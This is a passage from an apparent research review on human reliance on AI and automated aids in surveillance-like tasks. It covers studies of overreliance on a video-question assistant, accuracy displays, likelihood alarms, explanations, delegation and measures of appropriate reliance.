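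An operator may soon be able to type a question such as "Did anyone leave a bag on platform 2?" and get an answer instead of opening the recording. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, studied a similar choice with online videos. Their 917 participants answered 8,253 questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each answer was in one of three videos, which lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

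About a third of the participants had only the videos, while the rest could also question an AI assistant that had processed the videos. In the first two of three rounds, between 84% and 97% of the assistant's responses were correct. In the last round, the researchers instructed the assistant to give half of the participants who used it plausible wrong answers, and about one in ten of the responses to that half was correct.

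Møller and colleagues logged what people did before each answer, and counted footage as watched if someone had played more than half of the segment containing the answer. We can calculate from their counts how often people who consulted the assistant first then watched the footage.

| Round | Questions where people asked the assistant first | Share where they then watched the relevant footage |
|---|---|---|
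| 1 | 797 | 23% |
| 2 | 1,046 | 17% |
| 3, helpful assistant | 553 | 15% |
| 3, deceiving assistant | 576 | 23% |

Participants checked less often as the assistant kept giving good answers. When it began to deceive them, they checked more, but only as often as in the first round. Some must therefore have noticed that something was wrong, but most accepted what they read.

With the deceiving assistant, people who had not watched the relevant footage answered about 20% of questions correctly, compared with roughly half for people who had not watched it and had no assistant. Among those who had watched it, the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so a supervisor could not have identified the misled participants by asking how sure they were.

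This doesn't prove that watching the footage itself protected people. Participants chose whether to watch, and the more careful ones may have watched more often. The "watched" group also includes people who saw the footage before asking the assistant or who never asked it anything.

Skipping the footage was reasonable at first. With the helpful assistant, people who hadn't watched were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than people who had, and the assistant saved time, especially with long videos. But they formed this habit while using an assistant that then went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Surveillance software could also become less accurate after an update or when a camera moves, though probably not so sharply or suddenly.

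### Telling people how accurate the software is

The simplest information to show operators without being asked is the software's track record, which can be expressed in several ways. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of them in a simulated surveillance task, an earlier version of the drone task that Schuler used. Sixty students worked with a less accurate aid for 50 trials and a more accurate one for another 50. Each group saw different figures on screen throughout. One saw the overall share of correct verdicts. Another saw the predictive values, which are the shares of alerts and of silences that are correct. The third saw the hit rate (the share of threats that draw an alert) and the correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials that draw none).

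| What people knew | Less accurate aid | More accurate aid | Silences accepted unchecked (less / more accurate aid) | Points per trial (less / more accurate aid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 74% | 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values of alerts and silences | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

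People who knew the predictive values accepted the most silences without checking, and people who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates accepted the fewest. The latter group also scored significantly lower overall than the other two groups, mainly because they left the steering task so often. The type of information made no significant difference to detection accuracy, trust or how often people followed an alert without checking. Everyone followed fewer alerts than Du and colleagues thought best. Some participants said steering was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs.

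Schuler later reanalysed these data and found that knowing the predictive values helped people treat alerts and silences differently. With the less accurate aid, those who knew the values checked 74% of alerts and, by the second half, only 14% of silences. Those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates checked 65% of alerts and 64% of silences in that half.

Hit and correct-rejection rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with how rare threats are, using Bayes' rule, to work out what share of alerts is correct. Few people can do this in their heads. Schuler cites an experiment in which 48 doctors correctly worked out the predictive value of a test in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

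Du and colleagues call the predictive values the "gold standard" for behavior, and suggest that if 97% of silences are correct, a person should check only 3 in 100. But nobody knows in advance which three to check. If checking one silence isn't worthwhile, neither is checking any other that looks the same. The higher scores are better evidence that the information helped people than how closely their behavior matched 97%.

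Their experiment also lacked a group that received no information about the aid's accuracy. Schuler included one in a study of 78 students, who were given no information, the aid's predictive values as percentages, or the same values as counts. The aid was correct 67% of the time when it gave an alert and 75% of the time when it did not. Total scores did not differ significantly between the groups. When the aid gave no alert, students with the counts accepted this without checking 48% of the time in the first quarter, compared with 28% for those with no information. The gap narrowed from 20 percentage points to 12 by the last quarter, and the overall difference was not significant.

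Two features of that study may have hidden a benefit of telling people how accurate the aid is. All students got feedback after every trial, so those who weren't told the aid's accuracy could learn it themselves, which an operator often can't do. The alerts were also correct two-thirds of the time, a rate that leaves people unsure what to do even if they know it.

### Confidence in a particular alert

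Unlike a system's overall track record, a confidence score can separate strong alerts from weak ones. Dadashi and colleagues tested such scores in a simulated CCTV system that helped people detect and follow targets. When the system reliably reported its confidence, people's workload fell significantly and their spare mental capacity rose. In a busy control room, that could give operators time to check alerts, but the finding doesn't show that people responded to alerts more accurately.

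A likelihood alarm turns the confidence score into a few graded messages. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared this type of alarm with an ordinary two-message alarm in a simulated subway checkpoint, where 30% of bags held a forbidden item. The aid was correct on 70%, 80% or 90% of bags, depending on the group. The sample was only 18 graduate students, six at each level of accuracy.

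Zhou's settings for the 90% aid show how much the extra messages could tell a screener.

| Alarm | Message | Bags per 100 | Share holding a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages | Danger | 34 | 79% |
| Two messages | Safe | 66 | 5% |
| Four messages | Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Four messages | Warning | 7 | 43% |
| Four messages | Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Four messages | Safe | 57 | 2% |

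The four-message version picks out 16 bags that deserve a closer look. A screener could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" and would then have the same information as with two messages, so nobody should do worse with four messages.

When the aid was 90% accurate, participants' sensitivity (d′) with four messages was 1.87, well below the 2.56 of the aid alone. With two messages, it was about 11% above the aid's. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion without adding much when the aid was nearly always right. That may be so, but the group had six people, so one or two who misunderstood the messages could have caused much of the drop.

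Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less accurate aids. The experiment gives little support for this, because the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% accuracy. Older studies that Schuler describes had mixed results. In one, six students did thousands of trials each, and a four-level alarm helped only when their other task was difficult. In another, a graded display of possible submarines changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but didn't improve their ability to tell targets from noise.

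Some evidence from surveillance video supports highlighting part of the picture. *Hotspot* describes a system that adds uncertain automatic detections to the video display. In its experiments, people did surveillance tasks better with this display than with basic computer vision or none. A highlight has an advantage over a score because the operator can look at the marked spot and judge what is there.

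### Reasons that defend a wrong verdict

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* tested the effect of explaining software's verdicts to users. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, judged 20 alerts about cyber-attacks on drone networks. The software was wrong about six of them. A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third also had a dashboard showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

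Because participants answered both before and after using the interface, the study could separate good changes of mind from bad ones.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
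| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy overall, but they also made people much more likely to give up a correct answer. The gains were larger than the losses because the software was right on 70% of alerts. People with the chatbot did about as well as if they had copied the software's answers.

Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), and the researchers suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made people less inclined to inspect the data. This is plausible, but the study's tests compare all three groups at once and don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The figures for keeping a right answer are also based on few cases, because only six alerts were wrong and each counted only for participants who had judged it correctly at first.

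The balance of gains and losses would be different in a control room. In the worked example, the operator disagrees with about 48 alerts in every 1,000 clips, and the software is right about fewer than four of them. If explanations changed her answers as much as they did in this experiment, a dashboard would help her catch about half an incident more and make her accept 12 more false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch, the gain would still outweigh the harm, by 27 to 12. With the chatbot, the two would be roughly equal, at 23 to 20. These are rough figures from a very different task, but they show that an explanation can mislead people often and still be worth having if misses are bad enough.

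### When another piece of information is worth having

New information should change the operator's mind only to the extent that it distinguishes real incidents from false alarms. Suppose she disagrees with an alert, so the chance of a real incident is 7.5%, and she can then get one of the following pieces of information. The rates are hypothetical.

| New information | How often it appears with a real incident | How often it appears with a false alarm | Chance of a real incident afterwards |
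|---|---|---|---|
| A second camera shows a threat | 95% | 5% | 61% |
| A second camera shows no threat | 5% | 95% | 0.4% |
| The software reports high confidence | 50% | 10% | 29% |
| The software gives a plausible reason, as it does for every alert | 100% | 100% | 7.5% |

The second camera improves her answer because its result could lead her to either accept or reject the alert, and because it doesn't share the first camera's blind spots. The drone photographs and news clips helped in the same way, settling the question regardless of what the software had reported. A colleague can help too, but probably less if he reads the alert before looking at the footage.

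Gathering information that can't change an operator's decision only delays her. The delay can do harm if she has other cameras to watch, just as time spent on checks took Schuler's students away from their steering.

The reason in the last row makes a wrong verdict more persuasive because it sounds like confirmation, even though it would have appeared whether or not the alert was true. If the operator treats it as equal to evidence from a second camera, she will put the chance of an incident at 61% when it is still 7.5%. If she normally sends guards only when the chance is at least 20%, she would then send them to a scene she had read correctly.

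The reason given for an alert is more useful if the operator can check it against the video. If the reason is "Person climbing the fence at the left of the frame," she can look there and see whether it is a man or a moving branch. She can't check "Behavior matches known intrusion patterns" in the same way, because it doesn't describe anything specific to look for.

Confidence scores help an operator only if high-confidence alerts are correct more often than low-confidence ones at her site. The scores were unreliable in the drone-network experiment because the researchers deliberately included high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct verdicts. A supervisor can test the scores by checking what really happened in a sample of past alerts and comparing the share of correct alerts at high and low confidence. If the two shares are about the same, it is better not to display the score.

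## Handing the decision to the software

An operator who delegates to the software can take the same action as one who agrees with it, but without judging the case herself. In the worked example, the software raises 67 alerts in 1,000 clips. An operator who opens every clip but defers to every alert sends guards out 67 times, and so does one who forwards the alerts unopened. But the first operator saw nothing wrong in about 48 of those 67 clips, so she knows how often she and the software disagree, and she can overrule it when the footage is very clear. The second operator learns about false alarms only if the guards report back.

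### Three meanings of delegation

Researchers use "delegation" to mean at least three things. The narrowest is letting the software settle a single case, as when two operators who disagree about a blurred clip accept the software's result. A broader meaning is switching the software on for a stretch of work, such as sending all alerts from a car park straight to the guards overnight. The third is only a stated intention to use the software unchecked next time.

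An operator who hands a single case to the software can consider how hard that case looks. If she hands over a whole night, she decides before anything has happened, so she can go only by the software's general record. If she only says she intends to hand over decisions, she gives up nothing and can still decide otherwise.

### What people say they would do

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured people's intentions to delegate a video task to AI. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events, such as what someone did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system and rated their trust in the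 system from 0 to 4. Finally, they imagined having a similar video to summarise and chose whether to reject the AI's help, use it but check its output, or delegate fully.

Of the 392 choices, 59% were to use the AI with verification, 29% to reject it and 12% to delegate fully.

| Trust rating | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
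| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Hardly anyone wanted to delegate to a system they distrusted, but high trust didn't usually lead to delegation either. Even at the highest trust rating, 37 of 64 choices were to verify.

Trust still mattered a great deal. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of relying more on the software (verifying instead of rejecting, or delegating instead of verifying) were about 15 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31. Someone with a 2% chance of delegating fully would then have about a 23% chance.

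The odds also rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive video (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), even at the same level of trust. This implies odds about 3.3 times as high for the seventh and last video as for the first. Trust did not rise steadily. The participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable with the AI or become tired. Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

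These participants were young engineers judging harmless clips, and their choices had no consequences. They had already watched each video, so they could often tell whether the AI was right. For 27 of them, the "AI" answers were the correct answers supplied with the videos. People may also check less than they intend to, since Møller and colleagues' participants usually didn't watch the relevant footage after asking the AI assistant.

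### Muting an AI teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players could delegate answers to AI teammates. The players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AIs for a game. In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut all its members out of that question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, but if they left it active, it could answer for them before they saw its answer.

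Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. Teams mostly based muting decisions on an AI's recent accuracy. They muted at the best possible moment only 9% of the time, and too late 73% of the time. However, Gor and colleagues defined the best moment using perfect knowledge of the questions to come. A real team has to see an AI make mistakes before it can know the AI is unreliable, so some delay is unavoidable.

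The other 18% of muting decisions came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a round of twenty. The paper also gives an overall average of 3.4 questions too early, but this can't be right if most decisions came too late. The timing figures are therefore less certain than the finding that muting helped.

In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of both AI teammates and then chose a final one. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and that AI answers misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. These rates measure agreement rather than delegation, because teams saw the AI answers before deciding. The rates are low partly because many of the questions involved little conflict.

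| Team's first answer | AI teammates' answers | Questions | Team's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Neither shared the team's answer | 967 | Kept it: 2.0% |
| Wrong | One shared the team's answer | 31 | Kept it: 64.5% |
| Right | At least one shared the team's answer | 604 | Gave it up: 0.5% |
| Right | Neither shared the team's answer | 62 | Gave it up: 12.9% |

On most questions that a team first answered correctly, at least one AI gave the same answer, so the team had little reason to change its mind. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a correct answer on 13% of questions, but this was a small sample (8 of 62). Teams were unsure of their first answer on 820 of the 998 questions where they could have corrected a mistake. When they were confident, they missed 17% of their chances to correct a mistake. The 13% and 17% rates are more relevant than the two overall rates to an operator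 with a definite reading of the footage.

Teams with two AI teammates adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it. This is close to handing over the decision in a single case, though the teams still had to choose between the AIs when the two disagreed.

### Pilots who could switch automation on

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) recorded delegation to automation as it happened. Seventeen US Army aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each, and could switch on automation for any task.

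The researchers recorded delegation, compliance and total time under automation. Delegation meant switching the automation on unprompted. Compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance dropped. The term therefore does not refer to compliance with an alert about a threat.

Delegation depended heavily on the task. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. System monitoring is probably the closest of the four to watching cameras. How long the automation stayed on was more strongly linked to delegation than to compliance.

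Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted any of the three behaviours. Their use of the automation also did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust. The aviators rated their trust in the automation as a whole, so those ratings couldn't explain why the same person handed over tracking but kept communications.

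### When the software acts unless someone stops it

An operator can also delegate by doing nothing, if the software is set up to act by itself. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) compared two such set-ups in a simulated drone-surveillance task, in which 101 students each managed four drones for an hour. They had to count the diamond symbols in aerial images, and to check that hostile tanks were correctly marked before deciding whether to authorise a weapon release. An automated aid recommended an answer to each task and was right 80% of the time.

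Under management by consent, nothing happened until the student accepted or changed the recommendation. Under management by exception, the software acted on its recommendation unless the student chose something else within 20 or 30 seconds.

| Measure | Acts only with consent | Acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Items never opened, per task | 5.1 | 7.1 |

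The first difference may come from the scoring. The consent condition counted letting the time run out as not following the aid, while the other condition had no such category. The rise in unopened items is better evidence that students left more to the software when it could act without them.

The two conditions also differed in what happened to unopened items. Under consent, the decision lapsed, but under exception, the software's recommendation went through even if it was wrong. Similarly, if a control room's alerts went to the guards unless the operator cancelled them, a busy operator would leave every alert she didn't reach to the software. If the alerts waited for her approval, nobody would respond to the ones she missed.

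### Trust weighed against self-confidence

On an older account, people hand over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) is an early source for this account. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set each of three controllers to automatic or manual. A statistical model based on their trust and self-confidence over time explained 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers. The model also included each person's standing bias for or against automation, so trust and self-confidence don't account for all of that figure.

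*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) describes two later papers by Lee and Moray on the same kind of plant. In one, faults in the manual controls lowered people's self-confidence and raised their trust in the automation, and they used it more. But in 25% of early trials and 13% of later ones, people kept manual control even though their trust was higher than their self-confidence. In the other paper, use of the automation rose as trust fell. Most of the faults had occurred under manual control, so people may have wanted to try something else.

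Drzakowski tested the account on baggage screening, a task closer to surveillance. In a simulation, 253 students searched X-ray images for guns and knives and could consult an automatic screener. They used the screener more if they trusted it and if they liked it. Their belief in their own ability had no significant effect, alone or in combination with trust.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found more support for the account. In the first of three experiments, about 150 students had to dispatch each truck as soon as it was full while also matching barcodes. They tried the job with and without an alert that signalled a full truck, then chose whether to have the alert for the next block. They made this choice once in an easy version of the job and once in a hard one. Students who turned the alert on still dispatched the trucks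 themselves, so they delegated only the watching.

Students who never chose the alert rated their self-confidence much higher than their trust in it, and the gap was smallest among those who chose it both times. But Patton collected these ratings after the students had chosen and worked through the block, so using the alert may have changed the ratings. Students who had first done the job by hand also chose the alert more often than those who started with it, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups. Something else must have influenced them, perhaps having seen how much the alert helped.

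Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided this timing problem by asking for ratings before each choice. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without first seeing the AI's answer. They were then shown the correct answer.

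Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate. Self-confidence mattered less, and they describe its effect inconsistently. In the abstract, they say self-confidence reduced delegation among people with the same belief about the AI, but in the introduction they say it didn't predict delegation once they had accounted for that belief.

Participants were also slow to change their beliefs about the AI, adjusting them after each round by only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. They carried these beliefs from one task to the next, so a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task meant a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, even though the AI was right 90% of the time about pictures and only 30% of the time about grammar. An operator could make the same mistake if she trusted software to spot abandoned bags because it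 had read number plates well.

The evidence partly supports the older account. People are more likely to hand over a decision when they have confidence in the software, and often less likely to when they have confidence in themselves, but comparing the two doesn't reliably predict their choice. People can also delegate when both are low. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a designer who was less comfortable delegating to AI than anyone else in the study but relied on it because they lacked the skills to do the task alone. The designer rated their confidence in the result at 1 out of 5.

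### Workload, fatigue, stakes and blame

Being busy affects some kinds of delegation more than others. The Army aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on automation when they rated their workload higher, but Ranes and colleagues report only task type as a significant predictor of unprompted delegation. In Lin's experiment, students with many side tasks left an average of 8.4 items unopened per surveillance task, compared with 3.9 for those with few. Yet the busier students followed the aid's recommendations slightly less often (73.0% versus 75.5%). In Drzakowski's baggage task, people who wanted to reduce their mental effort did not use the automatic screener significantly more.

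Patton's results suggest that how hard a task feels affects whether people use an automated aid. In the truck experiment, the hard version lowered performance but not self-confidence, and it had no significant effect on how many students chose the alert. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, perceived workload influenced use of the aid. These results are consistent with the older account if a task that feels harder also makes people less sure of themselves.

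None of these experiments deliberately varied how tired participants were. Lin cites a simulated driving study in which tired drivers were more likely to switch on optional automation, although it didn't improve their driving. But Lin also suggests that tired people may ignore automation they consider unreliable. In Lin's own busy condition, students who reported less energy and alertness had left more items unopened, but they gave these ratings afterwards, so falling behind may have tired them rather than the reverse. Fatigue is less likely to explain the rise in delegation in Chiatti and colleagues' study, because the session was meant to take only about 15 minutes.

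Higher stakes should make people delegate less if their own judgment adds something. In the worked example, doubling the harm from every error would at least double the effort worth putting into reading a clip. Chiatti and colleagues also expect people to keep more control when a task feels consequential, but they didn't test this. Lin's students followed the aid slightly less on weapon decisions than on counting symbols, yet they left more than twice as many weapon decisions unopened. The weapon task had blurred pictures and a shorter time limit, so these differences can't be attributed to the stakes.

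A wish to shift blame is a plausible reason for handing decisions to the software, but these studies did not test it. That wish could make operators delegate more or less. An operator who forwards a false alarm can point out that the software raised it, but if she never opened the camera that showed a real attack, her employer may blame her for not looking. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that they will have to explain any errors to a supervisor, and others that the software's supplier will be held responsible. If the second group delegated more at the same levels of trust and self-confidence, that would be evidence that people hand over decisions partly to avoid blame.

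## What the choices show about trust

A control room's log shows which alerts an operator acted on, dismissed or never opened, but it may not show how much she trusts the software. She may agree with an alert only because she saw the same thing herself, and she may follow or check the software for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates agreement from influence with two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the software's. The switch fraction is the share of conflicts in which a person adopts the software's answer. An operator whose own readings match the software's on 900 of 1,000 clips, and who never changes an answer, has an agreement fraction of 90% and a switch fraction of zero. The switch fraction measures how much the software changes an operator's answers, but not whether the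 changes make them more accurate.

Many researchers score reliance without considering what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice. Ten of them defined reliance by only the advice and the final answer, so anyone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the software has relied on it too much. By that standard, an operator who misses a parcel that the software also missed is over-relying, even if she would have missed it without the software.

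### Two scores for conflicts

Another ten of the studies used a pair of scores from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both scores cover only conflicts, and both require a recorded first reading. In plain terms, they measure correct switching and correct holding:

Correct switching = wrong first readings changed to the software's right answer / all conflicts in which the software was right

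Correct holding = right first readings kept / all conflicts in which the software was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They leave out cases where the person's first reading matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the software or on themselves. In surveillance, however, an operator who sees nothing may decide not to look again because the software has raised no alert either, and neither score would measure that reliance.

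Now suppose two operators each have 100 conflicts in their 1,000 clips, and the software is right in 60 of them.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the software was right (60 conflicts) | 45 | 45 |
| Switched when the software was wrong (40 conflicts) | 30 | 10 |
| Correct switching | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct holding | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conflicts decided correctly | 55 | 75 |
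| Final agreement with the software, all 1,000 clips | 97.5% | 95.5% |

Operator A agrees with the software slightly more often but uses it much less well. She switches in 75% of conflicts whether the software is right or wrong, so she could have done as well by switching at random at the same rate. If she had copied the software every time, she would have decided 60 conflicts correctly instead of 55. Operator B does better than the software because she can often tell when it is wrong.

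*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two scores by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The ratio is 1 for operator A and 3 for operator B. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly distinguish the amount of reliance from its quality. In their example, the software is right on 7 of 10 decisions. A person who follows it on 7 decisions could be right anywhere from 4 to 10 times, depending on which 7 they follow.

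### What the scores can hide

Schemmer and colleagues tried their scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews. After each answer, they saw the software's classification and could change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the software was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the software's classification.

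| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 30% | 39% |
| Correct holding | 72% | 69% |
| Switching when the software was wrong | 28% | 31% |
| Rated trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw only the verdict mostly kept their first answers, and they switched almost as often when the verdict was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people recognised wrong advice, but people who mostly keep their first answers will score high for holding without any skill at spotting errors. The highlighted words helped a little, raising the ratio of right to wrong switches from about 1.05 to 1.27. Rated trust barely differed between the groups, so a supervisor who looked only at the ratings would not have noticed any change.

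Improving correct switching can reduce correct holding. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more correct switching than explanations based on features of the case, but less correct holding than no explanation. A single combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

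In surveillance, high scores for both correct switching and correct holding can be misleading. In the worked example of 1,000 clips, the operator and the software disagree on about 142. An operator who decides "no threat" in every conflict scores 0.96 on both measures because nearly all of these clips are innocent, yet she misses all 5.2 real incidents among them. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch, her errors are equivalent to 260 needless dispatches. An operator who follows the software in every conflict scores 1 for switching and 0 for holding, but her errors are equivalent to only 124.

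Scoring alerts and silences separately solves part of the problem. The operator who always decides "no threat" would then score 0 for correct switching on alerts, because she never accepts a correct alert she disagrees with. The operator who always follows the software would still look over-reliant, even though following it is the best policy when she can't take a second look. Schemmer and colleagues accept this in principle. They write that if the software's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, people should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are on average.

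### Scoring delegation and requests for more information

These scores apply only when the operator either keeps her first reading or switches. If she can also delegate or ask for more information, researchers must decide how to count those answers. Suppose another operator gives a first reading of every clip and then chooses among all four answers in her 100 conflicts with the alerts.

| Answer | Software right (60 conflicts) | Software wrong (40 conflicts) |
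|---|---|---|
| Agree | 30 | 4 |
| Disagree | 6 | 16 |
| Delegate | 12 | 8 |
| More information | 12 | 12 |

Suppose also that the extra information leads her to the right decision in 11 of 12 cases, whether or not the software was right. Her scores then depend on the coding.

| Coding | Correct switching | Correct holding |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out delegations and requests | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Count delegations as switching, leave out requests | 0.88 | 0.57 |
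| Count delegations as switching and requests as holding | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Count delegations as switching and requests by the final decision | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Her behaviour is the same in every row, but her score for correct holding ranges from 0.57 to 0.80. Counting requests by the final decision gives her credit for what the second camera or the guard found, which may have little to do with how well she judged the software. Counting them as holding treats asking for a check as a rejection. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the counts for all four answers, along with the final decisions.

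In a working control room, if an operator passes on an alert without opening it, that alert counts toward neither score, because she has made no judgment of her own to compare. If she does this with the hardest clips, the scores for the rest will make her judgment look better than it is.

### Whether behaviour matches trust ratings

If people's choices reveal their trust, the choices should match what people report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate match. People's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to rate their reliance lower.

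In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues tracked trust during a task somewhat like surveillance. Twelve people supervised software that searched simulated satellite data for troop movements. Every 30 seconds, two of its classifications appeared, and participants could leave them alone or open a review screen. The screen showed the images and the software's confidence, and participants could then agree or disagree. Reviewing took time away from their other work, which included choosing areas of a map for the satellites to scan. The software was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds, giving 2,304 ratings over four days.

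The researchers built a statistical model to predict trust ratings from clicks, questionnaire answers and signals from the heart, lungs, skin, eyes and brain. A selection procedure kept 11 of the 16 task measures, a larger share than it kept from any sensor. The 11 included how often people reviewed or ignored classifications and how often they agreed. The model explained about 64% of the variation in trust on trials not used to build it.

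This result doesn't show how well choices alone predict trust, because the model combined them with all its other inputs. The held-back trials came from the same 12 people as the rest of the data, some of whom gave consistently high or low ratings, so the model may have done well partly by learning each person's usual level of trust. It did worse when the researchers tested it on people who were not in its training data.

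In a follow-up with ten people, the same research group inferred trust from electrical activity in the brain rather than from people's choices (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026, *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*). They did so partly because behaviour can reflect workload, strategy or the situation as well as trust. In their own task, for example, participants' pay depended on how many classifications they revised and how accurately, which gave them a reason to review the software's work however much they trusted it.

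*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) directly compared participants' choices with their trust ratings. The 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, which were good in some three-minute phases and poor in others. Participants could inspect a suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject the whole set without inspecting it. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 about every 30 seconds.

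Participants inspected 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. Their choices varied significantly with their latest trust rating, and they accepted sets unread more often when their trust was high. This fits the researchers' view that accepting suggestions unread shows high trust, inspecting them shows moderately low trust, and rejecting them unread shows very low trust.

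However, the experiment can't establish that ranking. Few people accepted suggestions without reading them, but the task discouraged this because the software then picked one of the listed paths at random. Inspecting a path took only a click, and Hartzler and colleagues think people inspected so many because they were not very busy. Doubling the number of drones to eight changed neither trust nor responses, but checking may still have been easy with that many. The high rate of inspection is therefore weak evidence of low trust.

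### How each answer changes trust

Trust affects people's choices, and the results of those choices affect trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured this in a memory task. The 75 participants viewed 150 pictures and later tried to pick out the ones they had seen, each paired with a new picture. In each of 40 trials, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and answered again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

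| First answer | Software's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

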